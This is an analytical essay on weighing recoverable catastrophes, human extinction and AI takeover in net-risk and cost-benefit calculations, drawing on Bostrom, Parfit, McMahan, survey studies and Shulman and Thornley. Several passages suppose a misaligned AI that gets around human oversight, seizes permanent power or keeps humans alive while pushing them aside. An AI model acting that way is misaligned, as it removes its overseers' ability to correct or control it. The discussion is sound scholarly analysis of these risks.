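# Weighing recoverable catastrophes, human extinction and AI takeover against one another

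## The outcomes to be compared and the form of a net-risk calculation

A net-risk calculation adds up the losses a society should expect from catastrophes if it develops a technology, and compares that total with the losses it should expect if it abstains or waits. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have used the idea, often only in outline, to argue that the technology is worth its dangers. They grant that AI might cause a catastrophe, but say it might also prevent a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster.

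The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a full recent version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence (roughly, AI far beyond human ability, though Bostrom declines to define it exactly) could advise governments on the consequences of large decisions, help them avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Without it, some 170,000 people still die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity remains exposed to dangers that Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. So there is no safe baseline, and the choice is between "different risky trajectories". Bostrom compares it to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. The operation may kill the patient at once, while the untreated disease carries a small daily risk that accumulates. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette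 because a player who refuses to pull the trigger faces no danger.

Versions of this view are common. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that AI was on its way, though he also named misuse and loss of control as serious risks. On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, holds that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, found six chains of reasoning, from five speakers, that included the claim that superintelligent AI would solve humanity's existential threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this premise, arguing that hurried AI development could raise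 the risk of nuclear war by undermining deterrence.

If AI would lower the other risks, the usual next step is to compare two probabilities. In June 2025, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman suggested to Google's chief executive that people should compare "p(doom) with AI" with "p(doom) without AI", p(doom) being slang for the probability of catastrophe. Pichai agreed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) had already made a more careful comparison, between the existential risk from AI and the sum of all other existential risks. If the risk from AI is relatively high, delaying superintelligence will tend to lower the total risk, and if it is relatively low, delay will tend to raise it.

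That reasoning works if everything in the sum is about equally bad. The 2022 paper nearly meets this condition because it covers only existential risks. "Doom" is a broader category. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, a web page with sliders, covers risks from unaligned superintelligence, nuclear weapons, nanotechnology, biotechnology and physics, and gives one probability of doom if the world pauses AI and another if it does not. But a nuclear war with billions of survivors and a permanent seizure of power by machines are different losses. Someone who thinks the seizure is a hundred times worse than the war, or half as bad, learns little from a figure that counts them equally.

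### Four outcomes, and three pairs that people confuse

A *recoverable catastrophe* is a disaster that kills many people or destroys civilisation but leaves survivors who could rebuild. The category overlaps with global catastrophic risk, a term with no agreed definition. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. Nuclear war is the standard example. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges it unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's capacity to deal with other threats.

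*Human extinction* is the death of every human being. The definition doesn't cover what happens afterwards, which has to be stated separately. A *successor* is any being, biological or artificial, that comes to use the resources humanity would have used. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no immediate successor, but an AI system that killed everyone might itself be one.

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems whose goals conflict with those of their makers seize effectively all power, whether or not humans survive. A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than has ever occurred. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes such a future, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Either humans or machines might control it.

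The first distinction is between extinction and *existential catastrophe*. Under Bostrom's definition, which *Beyond Existential Risk* restates, an existential risk threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its "potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs when either of these happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that human extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for such a catastrophe. It is not necessary because a totalitarian regime could permanently control the whole world, or a misaligned superintelligence could push humanity aside and create a future of almost no value while keeping humans alive, perhaps in comfort, much as people have conserved giant pandas.

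Extinction is not sufficient for existential catastrophe either, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The human species must end eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end can count as a catastrophe. The species as such also doesn't matter from an impartial standpoint. If humans evolved into something else, or another kind of being replaced them, this need not be a catastrophe if the successors had the intelligence and capacity for wellbeing that made humans special.

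Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean extinction caused by AI. That is harmless in an essay about whether AI will kill everyone, but it would cause problems in a calculation that also has to include the panda case. Other writers broaden the term by adding a vague clause. Benthall (2026) took the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase of Samuel Marks's and asked which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad. Greaves offers one possible answer, which is to use premature extinction as the benchmark and call any event about as bad as that, or worse, an existential catastrophe. She adds that the benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which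 some moral views deny.

An AI takeover also need not cause human extinction. It may leave people alive, as in the panda case, or kill them without any hostile intent. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets around it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, indifferent to whether humans survive. A takeover also does not determine how much value the future will hold. Greaves observes that even an AI that felt nothing and replaced humanity entirely might go on to create large numbers of beings who lived very well. A takeover that killed everyone would fit two of the definitions above, so a calculation must count it only once. It fits most naturally under takeover, with the extinction entry kept for cases that leave no successor.

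The remaining pair is collapse and unrecoverable collapse. Greaves's list of existential catastrophes includes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds advanced technological civilisation. If the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, the same war would be a recoverable catastrophe. People living just after the war could not tell which of the two had happened. Greaves similarly notes that people living shortly after a totalitarian takeover of the world might think it permanent but could not be certain.

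For this reason, a calculation made in advance needs an average over the possible aftermaths. This average is the *recovery factor*, the share of expected long-term value that remains after a recoverable catastrophe. A factor of 0.9 could represent a 10% chance that civilisation never recovers and a 90% chance that it recovers fully, or certain recovery to a world that is 10% worse. The calculation gives the same result in both cases, although they raise different historical and moral questions.

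### Expected loss

The general form of the calculation is short. For each possible world, the one with the technology and the one without, list the catastrophes that could occur, multiply the probability of each by the value it would destroy, and add:

Expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + (p₃ × L₃) + …

Here p is the probability of an outcome and L is the value lost if it happens. The world with the smaller total has the lower net risk. The outcomes must not overlap, and every loss must be on the same scale. Benthall starts from a similar formula, in which risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of whatever is exposed to it, times the vulnerability of the exposed thing. The product of the last two factors corresponds to L. He notes that the largest possible exposure is all the human life that would otherwise be lived until the sun burns out.

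*Expected value* is an average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Gowers uses it when he says that reducing the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The figure is a way of ranking actions before anyone knows what will happen. It doesn't describe any actual future, because AI either kills all eight billion or so people or does not. Greaves adopts expected value as the orthodox choice, but allows that people who favour a different decision theory can substitute their own measure.

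L is the harder part, because people disagree about whose good counts. On the *person-affecting view*, how good or bad an outcome is depends only on how it affects people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Extinction is then terrible for the people who die in it, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. If we count only deaths, a war that kills half of all living people is, on this view, about half as bad as extinction.

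Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now living, and its results depend heavily on that restriction. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, an immediate launch lengthens the average life if the chance that it kills everyone is below roughly 97%. The statistician Olle Haggstrom remarked that this single-minded focus is very unlike Bostrom, whose earlier work on the vast populations of the far future helped to found longtermism. In a note to the paper's online posting, Bostrom explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for length, and that he would not treat the paper as an all-things-considered verdict.

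The *total view* holds that an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who would otherwise never exist. If the future could be long and populous, most of the wellbeing lost through extinction would be that of people not yet born, so on this view a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that leaves survivors. Derek Parfit's well-known comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction concerns this difference. Greaves notes that the enormous badness of premature extinction follows quite naturally from the total view, but that the implications of a person-affecting view are much less clear.

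To put such losses on one scale, let *long-term value* be the total good minus bad in the whole future, scaled so that the future expected without a catastrophe is 1 and an empty future is 0. The loss from extinction without a successor is then 1, and the loss from a recoverable catastrophe is 1 minus the recovery factor. The loss from a takeover is 1 minus the *takeover value*, which is the expected long-term value of a future controlled by misaligned AI. The takeover value may be negative, for example if such futures held more suffering than happiness on average, and the loss would then be greater than 1.

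A sum over catastrophes can still leave something out, since a technology may also change how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects. Write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future in that case, with x for the action under consideration and b for a baseline of doing nothing in particular. The gain from the action is then

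(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The paper's example is a world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but whose authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasted. With K_b set at 1, the first term is a gain of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.05, so the world with this government is worse overall despite being safer. The example is part of a broader argument against treating futures as either very good or worthless. It also shows why even a correct figure for existential risk that excludes recoverable wars may not be enough to choose a policy.

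### An invented example

Suppose that without advanced AI there is a 10% chance of a recoverable war and a 1% chance of human extinction with no successor. With AI, those chances fall to 2% and 0.2%, but there is also a 5% chance of AI takeover. Suppose also that the outcomes are mutually exclusive, the recovery factor is 0.9, and the takeover value is 0.

| Outcome | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Value lost if it happens | Expected loss without AI | Expected loss with AI |
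|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable war | 10% | 2% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Human extinction, no successor | 1% | 0.2% | 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| AI takeover | 0% | 5% | 1 | 0% | 5% |
| Total | 11% | 7.2% | | 2% | 5.4% |

In this example, AI lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 11% to 7.2% but raises the expected loss of long-term value from 2% to 5.4%. AI removes four-fifths of the risk of war and four-fifths of the risk of extinction, but together those reductions preserve only 1.6 percentage points of long-term value, less than the 5 points lost to the risk of takeover. The inputs were invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real risks.

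## Whether human extinction is much worse than near-extinction

In the invented example above, extinction was counted as ten times as bad as a recoverable war. That ratio depends on what happens afterwards. The number of deaths alone can't justify it, because a war can kill nearly everyone, and extinction would add only the few survivors. The best-known defence of the view that extinction is much worse takes up about a page at the end of a book by the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

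Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, but he thought the difference between the second and third is "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second. He expected most people to disagree. His reason was that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion, so if civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second.

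Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him that human extinction would be much worse than near-extinction. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all future happiness. Other people think the sum of happiness matters little and care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements of these kinds are still to come.

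### The premises

The argument needs four premises. The survivors of the 99% war would recover, their future would be long, it would be good on balance, and the lives or achievements that extinction prevents count as a loss. Some algebra shows how much depends on each. Let D be the value lost if everyone now alive dies, F the value of everything that would come after them, and r the recovery factor, applied here to F alone. The two gaps are then:

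Peace to the 99% war: 0.99D + (1 − r)F

The 99% war to extinction: 0.01D + rF

If F is zero, the gap between peace and the war is 99 times the extinction gap. If r is 0.9, the extinction gap becomes the larger one once F exceeds about 1.2 times D, a condition that is easy to meet. But however large F is, the extinction gap can't exceed r/(1 − r) times the other gap, which is nine times when r is 0.9. So if r is one half or less, the extinction gap is never the larger one.

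So the argument depends heavily on the survivors of the 99% war being able to recover, which Parfit assumes in the passage without defending. Whether they would rebuild is an empirical question, and the size of r depends on the answer.

Parfit's billion years is how long the Earth will stay habitable, which is only an upper limit on how long people will live on it. A 2021 review of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books worked through a simple model. Ord, an Oxford philosopher and former student of Parfit's, puts the existential risk over the next century at about one in six. If the same risk recurs every century, humanity can expect about six more centuries. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, as Bostrom assumed, and the population stays constant, F would be roughly 15 times D. With r at 0.9, the extinction gap would then be a little over five times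 the other, so a short future weakens Parfit's conclusion but doesn't reverse it.

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also used the model to raise an objection. If people could eliminate every risk of their own making, only the natural risk of about one in 10,000 per century would remain, and the expected future would grow to 10,000 centuries. Each reduction in risk lengthens the expected future, which makes the next sacrifice for it look more worthwhile, and this repeats without limit. Philosophers often take unlimited demands as a sign that a moral theory is mistaken. But this is mainly an objection to a duty to protect the future at any cost, and someone can reject that duty and still think extinction far worse than a war with survivors.

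### Whether the future would be good

Parfit was cautious about this premise in later work. Mogensen (2023) recounts in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit returned to the question in 2011 and said only that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen remarks that this falls well short of saying they will. If the future held more bad than good, F would be negative and recovery would be worse than extinction.

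Whether human extinction is much worse than near-extinction depends heavily on whose wellbeing we count. The total view adds up wellbeing wherever it occurs, including in animals. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and writers disagree about whether such lives are worth living. Populations of wild land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28% over about four decades. Mogensen points out that if wild animals have lives worth living, a long human future may displace a great deal of wellbeing, so human happiness alone can't settle the question. If most of their lives are not worth living, their decline may count in humanity's favour.

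Other theories of population value can change the answer again. On *critical-level* views, a population's value is found by subtracting a fixed level c from each person's wellbeing and adding up the results. Suppose c is 10. A billion future people at 8 would have lives worth living but would lower the total by two billion. A long future full of such lives would therefore be worse than no future. On the *average* view, a population's value is its average wellbeing per individual. A billion further years at the usual level would leave that average unchanged, so extinction would lose nothing of value. Mogensen adds that if the creatures who have lived so far, most of them wild animals, had bad lives on average, then even somewhat bad human lives could raise the average and count as an improvement.

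Parfit's appeal to science and art has a similar weakness. Mogensen notes that it seems to rank worlds by their single greatest achievements, so a longer future can only improve a world's ranking. People don't always judge excellence that way. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*. If the same is true of a species, a long and mediocre future could make humanity's overall achievement less great.

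### Lives that never begin

Even if the future would be long and happy, most of F drops out of the calculation on a person-affecting view. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and extinction also kills the remaining 80 million. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the war is therefore 99 times the difference between the war and extinction. The ratio is smaller if the survivors have long lives to lose and larger if life after the war is barely worth living, but neither adjustment brings it near Parfit's result.

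In a posthumous article, Parfit (2017) discussed the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. Such principles imply that it would not be worse if there were no people at all, which Parfit counted against them. *Reasons and Persons* had already set out the underlying difficulty, which he named the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when children are conceived, and so which people come to exist. A policy that ruins the distant future may therefore harm nobody, because the people living then would not otherwise have been born. Most of us still think such a policy wrong. Parfit concluded that morality needs an impersonal principle, but admitted that he had not found one free of absurd results. Adams (1989), responding to the book, strongly disagreed with the move towards impersonality and argued that some of the paradoxes about the future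 have solutions Parfit had not considered.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan tried to show directly that possible people matter. He starts from the claim, which few dispute, that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than no life. He thinks the best explanation is that creating that person would be bad for them. But if coming into existence can harm someone, it can also benefit someone. And if there is a moral reason to benefit people, there is a reason to create people with good lives.

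One response is that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. The miserable child can complain about being created, but nobody exists to complain when a happy child is not created. McMahan answers with a version of the non-identity problem, in which a short-sighted policy slightly benefits people now alive and lowers the quality of life for everyone born later. Because the policy also changes who is born, none of those later people can complain, and the principle would permit it. He takes that as sufficient reason to drop the principle.

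Many people stop short of McMahan's conclusion and hold the *procreation asymmetry*: adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Critics have long said that this favours extinction, since every large future contains some miserable lives and the happy ones can't make up for them. Mogensen shows that the inference fails, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher John Broome. Compare three worlds:

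- Afryea lives alone, with wellbeing of 5.
- Afryea has 6, and a second person, Beom-seok, has 1.
- Both have 5.

If adding a good life is neutral, the world where both have 5 is not better than the one where Afryea lives alone. But it is clearly better than the world where they have 6 and 1, since the total is higher and equally shared. So the world with 6 and 1 can't be better than Afryea's life alone, even though Afryea gains and adding the other life was supposed to be neutral. The added life has offset a real improvement, and with different numbers it can offset a real loss.

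Happy lives may cancel the badness of the miserable ones, so the asymmetry does not make extinction desirable. But they may also cancel whatever else is good about humanity's survival. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that extinction is better than survival, worse, or exactly as good, which is a problem for a calculation that needs a number for F.

### Reasons that do not count possible people

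McMahan doubted that the benefit of life to future people fully explains why extinction seems so much worse than near-extinction. If humanity could live on either one planet or two, declining the second would prevent about as many happy lives as extinction would if there were only one. Yet almost nobody thinks declining it would be comparably bad. He offered two other possible explanations: extinction would end the development of human culture, and the prospect of it would deprive living people of much that gives their lives meaning.

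The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if people learned that everyone would die a century from now, or that no more children would be born, much of what they do would lose its point, such as searching for a cure for cancer or building more just institutions. Friendship and games might still seem worthwhile. The reviewer of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books preferred this argument to Ord's own reasons for protecting the future. It gives people a reason of their own to care about humanity's survival, whatever they think about possible people. But this concern for later generations probably fades with distance, since few of us are disheartened that the universe will end in billions of years.

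These reasons apply to some extinctions more than others. A war that killed everyone overnight would leave nobody to know that no one would come after them, and McMahan sets aside the question of whether being the last generation is bad for people who don't know that they are. A war that killed 99% of people would also destroy many languages, institutions and unfinished projects, so part of the cultural loss counts toward the difference between peace and that war. Only the loss of what the survivors could have carried on counts toward the difference between that war and extinction.

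Others value humanity the way people value an old building or a species, as something to preserve for its own sake. On this conservative view, which Mogensen traces to the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, extinction destroys something irreplaceable and near-extinction does not. The view doesn't require a large or growing population. Mogensen doubts that it gives us much reason to preserve humanity, because humanity is capable of great evil as well as great good and is itself destroying other species that a conservative should want to keep.

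### What the views imply about extinction by AI

Philosophers who write about extinction fall into three broad camps. Some think it is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Others think it also brings a further loss, such as happiness, knowledge or art that will never exist. A smaller group thinks a world without people would be better than one with them. If a catastrophe killed more and more people over a week, nearly everyone in the three camps would agree that it got worse with each death. But once the last person dies, the first camp thinks the badness stops rising, the second thinks it rises sharply, and the third thinks things start to improve.

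If a superintelligent AI caused the extinction with weapons or engineered diseases, people in all three camps would call the killing terrible, including most supporters of extinction, who want humanity to end through voluntary childlessness. On the deaths-only view, it would be the worst disaster possible because no other could kill so many, though a disaster with a handful of survivors would be almost as bad. If people saw the end coming, their despair would add to the harm. If the AI killed everyone instantly and painlessly, how bad that was would depend on whether death harms someone who never feels it.

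The views differ most if the AI harms nobody. Suppose it persuades everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the last person dies of old age about 120 years later. Someone who minds only suffering and early death would have no objection, and supporters of extinction would be pleased. On the further-loss view, this would still be a catastrophe, perhaps nearly as bad as the violent extinction, because the same future is lost.

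AI also makes the further loss from extinction harder to assess, since, as Greaves pointed out, a successor might realise some of the value that would otherwise be lost. Some philosophers go further and count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. By that definition, an AI could kill all eight billion people without causing human extinction. People who favour extinction because it would end human cruelty to other animals face a related problem, since an AI that took over the planet might treat animals no better.

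Whether a gamble on AI looks worthwhile can depend on which view one takes. In one hypothetical case, AI lowers the chance of a war that kills 99% of people by two percentage points, but raises the chance of extinction, with no successor of any value, by one. Someone who counts only deaths should accept this gamble, because the expected deaths avoided are nearly twice the expected deaths added. But if only long-term value counts, and the recovery factor is 0.9, the gamble should be refused, because the lower risk of war saves 0.2% of the future's value in expectation while the added risk of extinction loses 1%.

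### Domination or death

During the Cold War, people argued about a choice of this kind under the slogan "better red than dead". McMahan thought the slogan too crude, since it usually expressed a preference about one's own life or country and left out everyone else, including later generations. He compared the risks instead, and argued that nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination, both for people alive at the time and for future generations. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on conventional defence, nuclear war would become less likely and domination more likely. Disarmament would therefore be better than the existing policy of deterrence, unless it raised the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war. He left open whether some third policy, such as keeping a very small arsenal, would be better still.

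Gregory Kavka had defended a rival rule, that people who can rank two disasters but have no reliable estimates of how bad or how likely they are should minimise the chance of any disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that disarmament would cut the risk of nuclear war from 10% to 2% and raise the risk of domination from 2% to 12%. The total chance of disaster would rise from 12% to 14%, so Kavka's rule favours deterrence. But if nuclear war is more than 1.25 times as bad as domination, disarmament has the lower expected loss. McMahan also questioned whether deterrence offered the better chance of avoiding both disasters.

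McMahan's case for judging nuclear war far worse than Soviet domination rests largely on the risk of extinction. He argued that descendants born under Soviet rule could hardly complain about it, since they would not have existed without it. He thought it mattered more that future people exist than that they escape a tyranny that would probably end one day. When he wrote the essay in 1983, most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. According to a note added later, extinction had come to look much more probable because of the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. More recently, Ord judged that nuclear winter probably would not kill everyone, according to The New York Review of Books. McMahan had acknowledged that his argument is weaker if some people survive, but such a war would still leave fewer people,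 living worse lives.

This reasoning does not carry over easily to domination by AI. McMahan could assume that Soviet rule would eventually end and that humanity would outlast it. A misaligned AI might keep power permanently, in which case surviving under its rule would not preserve the future that made survival so important.

### What people think when asked

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about ordinary opinion. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, left out nuclear war, and lowered the toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction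 last then said whether the first two outcomes or the last two differed more in badness.

Besides this control version, the researchers wrote four variants. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing anyone. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The last described a utopia in which humanity recovers fully from the 80% catastrophe and then lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share of participants who judged the gap between near-extinction and extinction to be the greater of the two.

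| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people respectively, divided among the versions. The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order, including 17% of the British control group and about a third of the student control group. The increases among the public and the students were statistically significant, except the one for sterilisation in the American sample.

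Parfit had guessed right about most people. Schubert and colleagues attribute the result partly to sympathy for the victims, which draws attention to the immediate deaths, and partly to neglect of the long term. The sterilisation answers suggest that deaths are not the whole explanation, because nobody dies in that version and most people still found the difference between no catastrophe and 80% sterilisation greater than the difference between 80% and 100%. The effect of the reminder is also hard to interpret, because it told participants what to think about and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

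The utopia version is the most informative because it specifies whether humanity recovers and how long and how good its future would be, leaving open only whether a future that never happens is a loss. In that version, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the public sided with Parfit. Much of the disagreement in the control version may therefore be about what the future would be like, and less of it about whether possible people count. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Reflection may lead people towards Parfit's view, but the study measured only a correlation and did not change how carefully anyone thought.

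The replications among Americans and students came from the same team, and one of its members, Caviola, also worked on later studies of related questions. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China over five studies and found that they thought preventing extinction was a priority that deserved far more resources. The median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a long human history with few people alive at once, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years. They seem to value the continuation of the species apart from the wellbeing it contains, which is closer to the conservative view than to the total view.

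Surveys that include AI have mostly asked how likely extinction is. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of participants in 2023 agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to name the three things most likely to cause extinction within 100 years. The answers to these questions don't show whether people would think extinction by AI worse than a war with survivors, or whether it would matter to them that something intelligent remained.

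## Measuring catastrophes by deaths, life-years and money

Most official methods of comparing disasters add up the harm to people who are alive now or will be born within a few years, without settling whether possible people count. This harm is the easiest to estimate. It is nearly all the harm on a person-affecting view, but may be only a small part of it on the total view.

A hypothetical world of eight billion people, with an average of 40 years left to live, faces three possible catastrophes: a war that kills half the population, extinction, or an AI takeover that kills a tenth. The takeover's death toll is invented, and real estimates vary widely.

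| Measure of loss | War that kills half | Extinction | Takeover that kills a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Life-years | 160 billion | 320 billion | 32 billion |
| Quality-adjusted life-years, if the takeover halves survivors' quality of life | 160 billion | 320 billion | 176 billion |
| Cost to Americans of a 0.1-point rise in the risk | $1.2 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $0.2 trillion |

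Counting deaths makes extinction twice as bad as the war and ten times as bad as the takeover. But everyone alive today will die eventually, so over a long enough period all three totals come to eight billion, and so does the total with no catastrophe. The catastrophes change when people die, which a death count doesn't measure.

A *life-year* is one year of one person's life. The life-years lost in a catastrophe include all the years its victims would otherwise have lived. Counting life-years instead of deaths doesn't change the order in the table, because the victims are of average age, but it can when victims' ages differ. A disaster that kills 10 million people with 60 years left destroys as many life-years as one that kills 60 million people with ten years left. Survivors can lose years too. If famine and the loss of hospitals cut the war survivors' remaining lives from 40 years to 30,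 another 40 billion life-years are lost.

*Quality-adjusted life-years*, or QALYs, weight each year by quality of life, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. Using them can move the takeover up the ranking. If everyone starts at 1 and the takeover halves the survivors' quality of life, it becomes worse than the war, provided the war's survivors live as well as before. If it pushes their lives somewhat below 0, it becomes worse than extinction. But if the AI keeps people healthy and comfortable, like the pandas in the earlier example, there is no loss of QALYs beyond the deaths, and with better medicine there could even be a gain. Losing self-government lowers the total only if it makes people's lives worse.

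None of these three measures reflects whether a catastrophe is permanent. A takeover that lasts 80 years and one that lasts a billion years score almost the same, since nearly everyone now alive will be dead within 80 years. The loss from extinction is also capped at 320 billion life-years, however long humanity might have lasted.

Governments often convert deaths into money. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes the usual method, which starts from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. That was the US Department of Transportation's main figure in 2021 for the *value of a statistical life*, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The evidence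 comes from surveys and from behaviour, such as buying smoke alarms or accepting dangerous jobs for higher wages.

The $11.8 million figure applies only to small risks, because few people would accept certain death for that sum. Multiplying it by eight billion gives $94 quadrillion, which is more than all the wealth in the world and so doesn't measure what anyone could pay to prevent extinction. The table therefore prices a 0.1-point rise in risk instead, at $7 million a life for 330 million Americans. The ranking by money matches the ranking by deaths because the example spreads the deaths evenly. An agency that counted only its own citizens would give no weight to four billion deaths in a war elsewhere.

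### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley use these official prices to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

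Their proposed programme includes safer laboratories, prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

- A catastrophe that kills five billion of fewer than nine billion people gives each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
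- At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people already alive. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost, so the argument works even for someone who gives future generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley see this as an advantage over the usual longtermist argument, which rests on the loss of all the people who would never exist. Many people reject that premise, and the longtermist argument also seems to justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters in a democracy would not accept.

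The inputs are mostly cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The margin is much smaller if the government pays per QALY. At $100,000 per QALY and with the cautious inputs, the benefit is about $412 billion. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be about half the cost, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual measures would still pass a cost-benefit test.

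The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest input. It rests on a judgement that, in a huge set of possible worlds that fit our evidence about this one, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That seems plausible, but it hasn't been measured. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because COVID-19 gives some idea of the costs. One estimate puts the damage to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

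AI fits this framework less well. Ord's 10% is the estimated chance of an existential catastrophe, which could leave most people alive, but Shulman and Thornley use this figure as though every such catastrophe killed five billion. A takeover that spared most people would not count as a global catastrophe under their definition. A government that counts lives, as they do, will also spend a larger share of its budget on preventing nuclear war than one that mainly wants to protect the long-term future. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%.

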